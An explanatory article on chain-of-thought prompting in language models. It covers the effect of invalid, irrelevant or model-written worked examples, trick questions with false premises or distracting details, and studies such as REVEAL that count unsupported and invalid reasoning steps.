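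Wang and colleagues suggest that invalid examples work because their steps are still relevant and coherent. Relevant steps use the question's own numbers and subject, and coherent steps are ordered so that later ones build on earlier ones. To test this, the researchers changed the valid examples to make their steps irrelevant or incoherent.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
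| No steps | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid, but relevant and in order | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant steps | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues made the steps irrelevant by replacing both the numbers and the wording, so a question about Leah's chocolates came with steps about the length of Patricia's hair. GPT-3 then did worse on GSM8K than it did with no steps. They read 20 of its outputs and found 15 irrelevant to the question. Many were about cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which are common subjects of maths problems.

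The wrong answers in the irrelevant examples (21 for Leah's question instead of 39) may have caused part of that drop. When Wang and colleagues wrote about Patricia's hair but kept Leah's numbers and the right answer, the score was 32.8%. Irrelevant wording therefore lowers the score by itself, though by much less than the 11.0% suggests.

### False facts about athletes

Madaan and colleagues tried wrong examples on a wider range of tasks, again with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. On GSM8K, wrong equations such as 5 + 4 = 7 lowered the model's score only slightly, from 27.37% to 24.39%. Wrong calculations hardly affected its score on Date Understanding. On a number-sorting task, examples with the numbers in the wrong order raised the score from 60.6% to 64.8%.

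The result was very different for Sports Understanding, where Madaan and colleagues assigned each athlete and activity to a random sport, so that Jamal Murray became a soccer player and "perfect from the line" became part of soccer. PaLM's score fell from 93.67% to 46.02%, below chance and well below its score without steps.

Their explanation is that examples have to be accurate when the model needs them to work out the task. An arithmetic problem makes the task clear by itself, but with a sports question the model has to infer from the examples that it should compare two sports.

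Replacing the examples' content with neutral symbols lowered scores much less. PaLM scored 92.11% on the sports task when the word "ACTIVITY" replaced each activity, and 25.70% on GSM8K when Greek letters replaced numbers. But the sports score fell to 79.72% when the examples included an invented person, Adair Foster, whose sport was juggling paper cups, presumably because the task was no longer obviously about real sports.

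StrategyQA questions resemble the sports questions in this respect, so it is risky to conclude from the GSM8K results that false steps are harmless on StrategyQA.

### Examples written by a model

Writing examples by hand takes time, but a model can write them instead. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 questions with the instruction "Let's think step by step" and used its output as worked examples for other questions, a method they call Auto-CoT.

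Their first idea was to use the most similar other questions in the dataset as examples for each test question. GPT-3 scored 82.8% on MultiArith with these examples, compared with 78.7% with no examples, 86.2% with randomly chosen questions, and 91.7% with examples written by people.

The similar examples tended to spread GPT-3's own mistakes. Without examples, it had answered 128 of the 600 questions wrong. It still got 46.9% of those 128 wrong with similar examples, but only 25.8% with random ones.

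In one of these questions, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each potato takes 9 minutes, and GPT-3 has to work out how long the *rest* will take. The similar examples were also about chefs and potatoes, and in each of them GPT-3 had tried to work out the time for all the potatoes. It repeated that mistake here and answered 135 minutes. With random examples, it correctly multiplied the 7 remaining potatoes by 9 minutes to get 63. One of the random examples was also wrong, adding 8 children to a $35 restaurant bill to get $43, but that mistake was hard to repeat on the potato question.

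Auto-CoT therefore sorts the questions into groups by similarity and takes one from each. In MultiArith, GPT-3 had answered 52.3% of the questions in one of the eight groups wrong, so taking a single question from that group limits the harm it can do. The method also favours short questions with short solutions, because long solutions by the model are more often wrong. (Fu and colleagues could favour long solutions because people had written theirs.)

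Zhang and colleagues report that one or two wrong examples out of eight did not hurt overall performance. On ten datasets, including CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, GPT-3 did at least as well with Auto-CoT as with handwritten examples.

Examples similar to the test question are fine if their steps are right. When Zhang and colleagues used solutions from the training data of AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model scored 39.7% with similar examples and 36.2% with random ones.

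### Does the model reason or copy?

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 learned little about reasoning from the examples. They argue that it had acquired the skill in training, and that the examples mostly showed what the output should look like. Madaan and colleagues also suggest that examples remind a model of a task more than they teach the task. The valid solution to Julie's question fits this view well.

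But there is also good evidence that models copy from the examples. The potato mistake in the examples reappeared in the answer, and steps about Patricia's hair led to output about cats and dogs. When the examples contained Greek letters, 12.91% of PaLM's answers to ordinary GSM8K problems did too.

The effect of a mistake in the examples may depend on whether the model can apply it to the new question. Each of Wang and colleagues' invalid examples goes wrong in its own way, and no rule explains where the 6 in Leah's calculation came from. But counting all the potatoes is a mistake that fits every potato question. This would explain both results, but neither experiment was designed to test it. A direct test would compare eight examples that share one mistake with eight that each contain a different one.

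Models with more training on a task depended less on the quality of the examples. With text-davinci-003, the next version of GPT-3, invalid steps lowered the GSM8K score only from 54.5% to 51.5%, though irrelevant ones lowered it to 16.2%. Google had trained Flan-PaLM on written solutions to both kinds of task, and it scored 63.8% with valid steps, 64.4% with invalid steps and 64.5% with irrelevant ones. It scored 21.8% without steps, so it seems to have needed the examples only as a signal to write steps. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that strong models did about as well on maths without any examples, which fits the same trend.

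Wang and colleagues point out that a model that falls back on its training will get the task wrong when it is meant to follow an unusual procedure demonstrated in the examples.

### A bad prompt, corrected

The following made-up prompt contains most of these faults. Its new question comes from the StrategyQA examples that Wei and colleagues used.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| First example | Would a pear sink in water? No. A pear has a density of 0.6 g/cm³, so it floats. |
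| Second example | Would an apple sink in water? Apples grow on trees. The answer's no. |
| Third example | Would a cork sink in water? It would float. |
| New question | Could a llama give birth twice during the War in Vietnam (1945–46)? |

All three example questions are about floating, but the llama question requires comparing two lengths of time. One floating question is enough. A question that compares two numbers would be more useful than a second one, such as whether the square of hydrogen's atomic number exceeds the number of Spice Girls.

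**Number.** Four examples leave room for different kinds of question and for two answers of each type.

The density given for the pear is wrong, the remark about trees is irrelevant, and the cork example has no steps. Each new example should state the facts it needs and then draw the conclusion from them. Steel is a better choice than fruit because readers don't need to know which variety is meant.

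**Position of the answer.** The pear example gives its answer first, so the steps should move in front of it.

**Order.** All three answers are "no", and the corrected version alternates between "yes" and "no".

**Format.** The three endings are all different. "So the answer is" followed by one word will do for every example.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| First example | Would a steel key sink in water? Steel is about 7.8 times as dense as water. Objects denser than water sink unless they hold enough air. A key is solid. So the answer is yes. |
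| Second example | Does the square of hydrogen's atomic number exceed the number of Spice Girls? Hydrogen's atomic number is 1, and its square is 1. The group had 5 members. 1 is less than 5. So the answer is no. |
| Third example | Do hamsters provide food for any animals? Hamsters are small rodents. Owls and foxes eat small rodents, including hamsters. So the answer is yes. |
| Fourth example | Could Jackson Pollock have trained under Leonardo da Vinci? Leonardo died in 1519. Pollock was born in 1912. So the answer is no. |
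| New question | Could a llama give birth twice during the War in Vietnam (1945–46)? |

A good continuation would give the length of the war (6 months, according to Wei and colleagues) and a llama's gestation period (11 months), compare them and answer no. Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from arithmetic and sports questions, so it makes sense to try both prompts on a few dozen questions with known answers, and to read the steps as well as count the right answers.

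## Trick questions

A model given good worked examples can still fail on trick questions. False premises, irrelevant details and changed puzzles each cause different errors in the written steps, and different changes to the prompt help with each.

### False premises

Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, asked GPT-3, "Sally's cow died yesterday. When will the cow be alive again?" and added the zero-shot instruction "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 wrote that the cow must first be buried, which takes a few hours, and that a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months. It concluded that the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

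Cows do carry their calves for about nine months, but the question assumes that a dead cow will live again. The steps fit that assumption only through an unacknowledged switch from Sally's cow to another one. The gestation period is therefore an irrelevant step, and the conclusion is an invalid inference.

Davis reworded the question several times, and GPT-3 found a new way around the premise almost every time.

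| Change to the question | What the steps supplied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Sally's cow" instead of "the cow" | A living cow needs food, water and air | Someone would need to give it these |
| The cow is called Bess | Her bones could go to a museum or become fertiliser | She will be alive in a figurative sense |
| Alive "in the literal sense of eating grass and giving milk" | Burial, decomposition, resurrection | Judgment Day |
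| The cow is called Blue Bell | A vet could use CPR, a defibrillator and adrenaline | Revival is possible but unlikely |
| "That exact same cow" | Nothing | About nine months |
| "Will Bess ever be alive again?" | The facts in the question, repeated | No, never |

The last question uses "will ever" instead of "when", which removes the false premise that the cow will revive. GPT-3 then answered correctly, but this was one run at a setting that makes the output partly random, so it is only weak evidence that the wording made the difference.

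In another prompt, Davis asked how much milk Bess, a cow that had produced 7 gallons a day before she died, would produce in the next week. GPT-3 gave two solutions: "logically", a dead cow gives no milk, but "mathematically", 7 gallons a day for 7 days is 49 gallons. Davis also asked when a new bovine would join a farm with a cow and a sheep. GPT-3 stated that the cow eats 10 pounds of hay a day and the sheep 5, though neither figure appears in the question, and correctly added them to get 15.

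These trials can't provide a failure rate. Davis describes his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and he considered some of the cow replies correct or acceptable. He also left out about ten runs of another story that GPT-3 got right.

To measure how often a model falls for false premises, a fixed set of questions should also include sound ones, because a model that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. FalseQA, one such set, has 687 questions of each type, according to *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026). *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as asking for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them. The rate was 42.7 points lower for a Gemma model (about 26%)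 and 56.4 points lower for a Llama model (about 13%). The on-device model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

False premises are harder to spot when the person asking believes them. The CREPE benchmark consists of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that models answered these as fluently as the sound questions. Asking a model to check the premise first barely helped. On average, Qwen2.5-7B rated the soundness of sound questions at 0.93 and of those with false premises at 0.84.

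A filter can be better than the model's own judgment at screening out false-premise questions. In the same work, the system answered a question only if a trained probe scored it high enough. On four of five models, this cut the rate of answers to false-premise questions to between 7% and 9%. But coverage was only between 9% and 25%, so most of the sound questions went unanswered too. The subtitle of *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes a similar drawback, that weak checking of presuppositions degrades performance on general questions.

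Davis (2022) had run into the same problem. A LessWrong user had claimed that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense if prompted to answer nonsensical questions with "yo be real". Davis suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added "I don't know" as a third possible answer, gave one example of each answer without reasoning steps, and published every question he asked.

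GPT-3 correctly rejected Davis's question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it also rejected an unusual question that has an answer, responding "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It gave no answer on whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged this better than chance but "certainly not reliable".

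How firmly the user states a falsehood also affects whether models accept it. *SemVerBench* (2026) asked models which software versions satisfy a given requirement, and added a hint of the form "I think the answer is..." to 61 hard questions. A correct hint raised one Claude Sonnet model's accuracy from 67% to 97%, while an incorrect one typically changed zero to two answers. These hints were tentative, and the models could check them. By contrast, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) recounts a 2024 study of health questions, in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

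The safest approach for a user is probably to ask about the premise separately and neutrally before asking anything that depends on it. For example, a model can answer "Can a dead cow come back to life?" without having to supply a date.

### Irrelevant details

An irrelevant detail can make a problem harder even if it is true. School problems rarely include information the solver doesn't need, so a number in the question usually belongs in the calculation.

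To measure the effect, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a dataset called GSM-IC. They took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. (This would make him 14 when Claire was born, but the answer doesn't depend on him.)

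Shi and colleagues generated the sentences from templates and varied whether each sentence was on the same topic as the problem, whether it mentioned someone from the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. A number counted as similar if it was between one tenth and ten times some number in the problem or its solution. This produced 58,052 altered problems, of which they used 4,000.

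They measured micro accuracy, the share of altered problems that the model answers correctly, and macro accuracy, the share of the 100 original problems that it answers correctly in every altered version. They also divided each score by the model's accuracy on the original problems, to separate distraction from a general weakness at arithmetic.

With one worked example in the prompt, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones, so it kept 76.2% of its accuracy. Its macro accuracy, the share of problems for which it solved every altered version, was 6.0%. This is a strict measure because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem. A model with a 95% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, would solve all 40 only about 13% of the time.

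| Prompt for Codex | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8 | 15.0 |
| One worked example that contains a distractor | 76.8 | 14.0 |
| Both the distractor and the instruction | 78.1 | 17.0 |
| One worked example, most common answer of 20 | 88.1 | 30.0 |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 29.0 | 1.0 |
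| The same, with the instruction to ignore | 30.5 | 1.0 |

Irrelevant sentences were most distracting when they fitted in with the rest of the problem. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the extra sentence was off topic, but 63.1% when it was on topic. Accuracy fell by another few points when the sentence mentioned a person from the problem, while the size of the number in it mattered less. Often the model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. Sometimes it only repeated the irrelevant sentence among its steps, but still went wrong afterwards.

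The instruction was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." It worked at least as well as a worked example containing a distractor, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems, so there is little reason to avoid them. But each recovered only about a fifth to a quarter of the 22.6 points that Codex lost. Taking the most common of 20 answers recovered far more, but it takes 20 times as many runs.

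Harder worked examples, which usually help on multi-step arithmetic, didn't help on the altered problems. Shi and colleagues replaced their single two-step example with four examples, some of them longer. Accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems rose from 60.3% to 66.3%, but on altered problems with more than two steps it fell slightly, from 70.8% to 69.4%. When the prompts also included the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, the drop was larger, from 76.0% to 70.6%.

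Examples can also prepare a model for other kinds of noise in a question. *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on GSM8K and StrategyQA. The researchers introduced typos, replaced words with synonyms (giving sentences such as "She eats three repasts per day"), repeated a sentence, or stated an intermediate result. Synonyms lowered accuracy the most. Accuracy generally rose as more of the eight worked examples contained the same kind of noise as the test question. Typos were the exception, probably because the models' training data already contained enough of them.

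In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test, GSM-NoOp. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, described in BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason*, Oliver picks kiwis for three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Models subtracted the five small ones from the total.

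Accuracy fell by up to 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, dropped by 17.5%, although it counted all the kiwis correctly when BGR's reporter tried the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. They also found that models still struggled when the worked examples contained similar distractions. This conflicts less with Shi and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because distractors in the examples had only a small effect in GSM-IC too.

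The test may have been unfair. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, repeated it with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distractors, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. One that passed was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". In one that failed, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change his score.

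With all 945 questions, the drop in accuracy closely matched the original one, in which GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. With the 117 clearly irrelevant distractors, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

The post presents this as evidence that the old result no longer describes the best models. But GPT-4o was in the original test, and the post used its August 2024 version. If that version also copes with clearly irrelevant details, much of the original drop was due to the questions, even in 2024. The filter also has a weakness, because removing every distractor that a reader might take seriously removes the ones most likely to mislead a careless solver. A second model's audit would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, though the drop on those questions was also indistinguishable from zero.

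*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp with more human control. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested three clauses for each template, and a person picked one that was tempting but left the answer unchanged. Qu and Gomes also wrote a control version in which the same number appears in a neutral description. Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, got many of the tempting versions wrong. In 720 wrong answers, its written steps used a number that came only from the distracting clause.

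They then traced the error inside the model by copying its internal state from a control problem into the matching distracting one, layer by layer. The error seems to arise when the model chooses which operations to carry out, before it fills in the numbers. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads. So the model seems to form a wrong plan, which the steps then carry out. These problems can't show whether the plan is a mistake or a charitable reading of an odd question, because the distracting clause was chosen to be tempting.

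Irrelevant details still distract recent models in other tests. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added such details to school problems in Bangla, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 adjusted their reasoning to fit those details, often reaching wrong conclusions. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which is about failures of reasoning models, generates distractions with a prompt that asks for a long document rather than a single sentence. The document must match the problem's topic and echo typical mistakes but leave the correct answer unchanged.

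A user who knows that a detail doesn't matter can leave it out. If the text comes from somewhere else, such as an email or a report, it makes sense to add the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, and then to check the steps for irrelevant numbers.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

In an old riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of gunmen and a room full of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed three years to three days. One model still chose the lions, saying that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

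The claim about lions is false. Like the vet with the defibrillator, it is an invented step that makes the model's answer to the original riddle appear to fit the new one.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues collected 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, changing a number or a condition so that the answer changed too. Many became trivial. In one variant of the water-jug puzzle, a jug already contains the required 4 litres, so no pouring is needed. The team tested eleven models with a zero-shot instruction to reason step by step. The models scored close to perfect on the original puzzles, according to the paper, but none solved more than 60% of the variants.

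| Model | Variants solved (%) | With a stricter prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7 | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4 | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4 | — |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | — |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3 | — |
| Phi 4 | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.5 | — |
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 27.5 |

Reasoning training seems to help. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. However, the two models may differ in more than reasoning training.

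Some failures are debatable, as in GSM-NoOp. One variant has three ants on the corners of a triangle that "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and asks for the probability of a head-on collision. They all go the same way, so the answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave 3/4, the answer to the original puzzle. But one answer was explicitly based on reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Picking one fixed direction at random makes no sense, and a person could easily take it for a misprint. A better reply would have included both readings.

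Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined 50 reasoning chains from the five smaller open models to find where the reasoning went wrong. They treated each sentence as a step and split it into a premise and a conclusion.

| Label | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically sound step | Right | Right | 46–51% |
| Deductive failure | Right | Wrong | 25–35%, together with compounded failure |
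| Compounded failure | Wrong | Wrong | See above |
| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right | Under 6% |
| Declarative statement | Repeats a clue or an earlier finding | None | 17–19% |

In this reference, "deductive failure" and "invalid inference" mean the same thing. The most common fault in premises was insufficient evidence (24–27%), where a premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion. Unsupported assumptions made up 21–23%, premises that distorted or fabricated the puzzle's clues 18–22%, and errors carried over from an earlier step 17–20%.

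"Fortuitous correctness" describes single steps, not final answers. "A whale is a kind of seal, so it breathes air" would qualify, because the premise is false and the conclusion happens to be true. The low share of such steps therefore doesn't measure how often a whole chain reaches the right answer by luck, because that depends on how the steps combine.

The label is also less reliable than it looks. Three people applied the labels and agreed about 91% of the time, but an automatic version based on GPT-4o matched the human labels only 71% of the time. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's instructions define a right conclusion differently, as one that would follow if the premise were true. "The lions have starved, so their room is safe" would then count as fortuitously correct, even though the room could be deadly.

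The stricter prompt in the table tells the model to read the problem twice, solve it step by step and check the result against the original question. It also forbids memorised solutions, assumptions about missing information and "standard" interpretations that the problem doesn't state. The prompt raised the five open models' scores by 4.7 to 10.1 points. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues refined it by looking at failures on benchmark problems, so the gain might be smaller on new puzzles. Even with this prompt, four of the five models got most of the variants wrong.

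The tested versions of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models date from October 2024 to May 2025, and newer ones may do better. DeepSeek-R1 coped with the altered rules of *Absurd World*. That is compatible with the lion result if the difficulty comes more from a memorised solution than from the altered condition itself. The 2026 tests described here didn't rerun these variants or Davis's cow prompts on current models. The only old failure they show to be gone is the narrow one in which a clearly irrelevant clause derails school arithmetic, and they show this only for the three models in the LessWrong test.

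## Counting irrelevant and invented steps

To find out how often written steps are irrelevant or false, someone has to label many of them, including those that led to right answers. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, which presents the REVEAL dataset. They built REVEAL to test verifiers, but its labels also show how common each kind of bad step was. Anyone can apply the same procedure to a few chains.

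### How to label a chain

1. Split the chain into sentences and treat each sentence as one step. Replace pronouns with names, so that a checker can understand each step without the others.
2. Ask whether the step might help to answer the question. If not, it is irrelevant.
3. Decide whether the step is factual, meaning that it brings in new information, or inferential, meaning that it only draws a conclusion from the question or from earlier steps. A few steps do both.
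4. For a factual step, look for passages in a reliable source and compare them with it. Label the step fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported. Stop at the first passage that fully supports or contradicts it, or after three passages.
5. For an inferential step, assume that every fact in the chain is true, and ask whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps. If an earlier inference was invalid, leave this one unlabelled.

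Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the fifth rule with a chain about whether California or Texas has the larger population, shown below with every step labelled.

| Step | Relevant? | Kind | Against sources | Against earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas population is 39.53m. | Yes | Factual | Contradicted (about 29m in 2020) | — |
| California population is 39.24m. | Yes | Factual | Fully supported | — |
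| Thus, Texas has a bigger population than California. | Yes | Inferential | — | Valid |
| So the answer is Texas. | Yes | Inferential | — | Valid |

The figure for Texas is an invented step. The conclusion that Texas is bigger is also false, but it is a valid inference because 39.53 is more than 39.24. An annotator who marked the conclusion as a fault would count the same mistake twice.

One question from the pilot rounds asked whether a black widow would have any use for peaches. The model generated two true statements, that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit. It then concluded that a black widow would have use for peaches, which doesn't follow. Under the fifth rule, the final "So the answer is yes" gets no label because it rests on this invalid inference.

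A chain counts as correct only if the sources fully support every factual step and every inference is valid. Irrelevant steps don't count against it.

Jacovi and colleagues split the labelling into two tasks so that different people could check the facts and the inferences. Checking a fact means reading one paragraph closely and ignoring everything else, while checking an inference means following the whole argument, and doing one can interfere with doing the other.

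### What the labels showed

The questions came from the datasets StrategyQA, Sports Understanding, MuSiQue and Fermi. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, and Fermi questions ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three models from 2022 and 2023 answered the questions: Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and the much smaller Flan-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters. Each prompt contained six worked examples with steps that the researchers had checked.

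Software retrieved three paragraphs from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia for every factual step. Thirteen people did most of the labelling. Five of them judged each item and wrote a reason for every label.

The annotators often disagreed. Jacovi and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if people had assigned the labels by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, so the annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance.

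The researchers therefore set aside every chain with a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed. This removed 224 chains, or 18%, and left 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps.

Jacovi and colleagues examined 199 factual steps on which annotators disagreed. About a quarter of the disagreements involved background knowledge that only some annotators took for granted, such as that an animal with prey is a predator. Nearly as many were about whether a step was "partially supported" or "unsupported". Some were about tense, as when a step called Maradona a soccer player and the paragraph called him a former one. Of 52 disputed inferences, 42% involved a calculation or a change of units, and 23% were about relevance.

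The counts below cover only the chains that remained.

| What Jacovi and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Relevant steps | 98.6% of all steps |
| Fully supported factual steps | 43.8% of factual steps |
| Unsupported factual steps | 38.6% of factual steps |
| Valid inferential steps | 87.5% of inferential steps |
| Chains with a fact that was not fully supported | 77.3% of chains |
| Chains with an invalid inference | 18.5% of chains |
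| Chains correct throughout | 200 of 1,002 |

Only about 47 of the 3,360 steps were irrelevant. The standard was lenient, since a step passed if it "might be helpful". The worked examples were short and to the point, which probably helped too. In the experiment with Patricia's hair, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3 wrote mostly irrelevant steps after irrelevant examples. The 98.6% relevance rate therefore applies to models given good examples, and it could be lower with a careless prompt.

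The 87.5% figure for valid inferences is slightly doubtful, because the paper's own totals (1,063 of 1,250) give 85.0%. The lower figure seems more likely, because about 185 chains (18.5%) contained at least one invalid inference, and a rate of 87.5% would mean only about 156 invalid inferences in total.

Few chains were fully correct, almost entirely because of unsupported facts. Fewer than 30 of the 802 faulty chains failed only because of an invalid inference. The average chain had two factual steps. If each independently had a 43.8% chance of being fully supported, both would be supported about 19% of the time. The actual share of chains with every fact supported was 22.7%. A chain can therefore fail this test quite easily, and whether the model is at fault depends on what "unsupported" means.

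### Unsupported steps that were true

A step is unsupported if three paragraphs of Wikipedia neither confirm nor contradict it. To find out how many unsupported steps were false, Jacovi and colleagues checked a random sample of 40, ten from each question set. They judged 19 false and 21 true.

For 13 of the 21 true steps, the software found a relevant paragraph, but confirming the step required further knowledge. For example, one paragraph supported the claim that a computer scientist belonged to the Association for Computing Machinery, but only if the reader knew what "ACM" stands for. For six other steps, the paragraphs were irrelevant. Of the remaining two steps, one contained two claims, and the evidence supported only one of them. The other identified a basketball player only as "Brown", which misdirected the search.

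Commonsense steps are especially likely to fall into this group. "Pacifists do not support violence, including stoning" and "Cricketers do not kick field goals" are both true, but an encyclopedia is unlikely to mention either.

The sample gives a rough estimate of how many factual steps were both unsupported and false:

0.386 × 19/40 ≈ 0.18

That is about 18% of factual steps. With only 40 steps in the sample, the 95% range from sampling error alone is about 13% to 24%.

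The estimate is also weakened by taking ten steps from each question set, which gives the sets equal weight even though they probably didn't contribute equally to the unsupported steps. The Fermi questions may well have contributed more than an equal share, because they are hard to check against Wikipedia by design.

Some of the verdicts are also open to question. The paper prints 20 of the 40 steps and marks eight of them as not correct. For three of these eight, including the claim that the average American yard is 8,000 square feet, the only reason given is that the researchers found no evidence, which makes a step unsupported but doesn't show that it is incorrect.

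The researchers seem to have marked a fourth step wrong by mistake. The model wrote that the total volume of the oceans is 1.3e+21 litres, and the researchers commented that the volume is much more than 1.3e+12 litres. But the oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water, and a cubic kilometre is a trillion litres, so the model was right. Without these four steps, 15 of the 40 are false, and the estimate falls to about 14%.

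Contradicted steps have to be added to this. Jacovi and colleagues don't directly state what share of steps were contradicted, but it can be calculated from the pairs of steps and paragraphs that annotators compared. The paragraph contradicted the step in about 6% of the 3,502 pairs, or about 210. Annotators stopped at the first contradiction, so each of these pairs represents a different step, and about 11% of the 1,979 factual steps were contradicted.

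Roughly 25 to 30% of the factual steps were false. This failure rate is much higher than the rates for inferences or relevance, but much lower than the 56% that were not fully supported. The estimate excludes any false details in the partially supported steps and everything in the 224 chains that the researchers set aside.

Newer work doesn't always distinguish false steps from unsupported ones. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) has a model label each sentence of a chain about an article, and its instructions define a hallucination as any fact that the article does not support. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that searches the web for evidence and flags a step as a factual error if the sources conflict or if it finds none. This is sensible for a warning system meant to miss as few errors as possible, since the user then checks each flag. But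 counting the flags would overstate the number of factual errors, because about half of the flagged steps would be true if they were like REVEAL's unsupported steps.

In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a model with web search checks the facts in each chain, and the researchers discard any chain that contains a fact the model can't confirm or refute. In a small human evaluation, almost all of the verdicts it did give were correct. But obscure claims are harder to check and may also be more likely to be false, so the remaining chains could contain fewer false claims than the discarded ones.

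Any count should make clear whether it is a share of steps or of chains, because the two can differ. In REVEAL, the same labels give 56% when counted by factual step and 77% when counted by chain. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) usefully labels hallucinated and irrelevant premises separately, but its figure of about 65.4% for Llama 3 8B could refer to chains with a faulty premise or to the faulty premises themselves.

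### When the facts are in the prompt

Checking is easier when the model is supposed to take its facts from a given text. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave models this kind of task, with worked examples that included short explanations. They labelled each explanation the models wrote as a whole rather than step by step.

They call an explanation factual if it is grounded in the given text and does not contradict it, so a nonfactual explanation contains an invented step. They call it consistent if a human reader would agree that the answer follows from it, so when an explanation is inconsistent, the error is in the final step from explanation to answer.

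Ye and Durrett used three datasets, with 250 test questions from each. They created the first, SYNTH. Each item mixes simple statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", with distracting ones, and ends with a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The right explanation always consists of two of the statements, so a program can do the labelling.

The second dataset, AdvHotpot, pairs each question from HotpotQA with two paragraphs that support the answer and two meant to mislead. The researchers labelled these explanations by hand.

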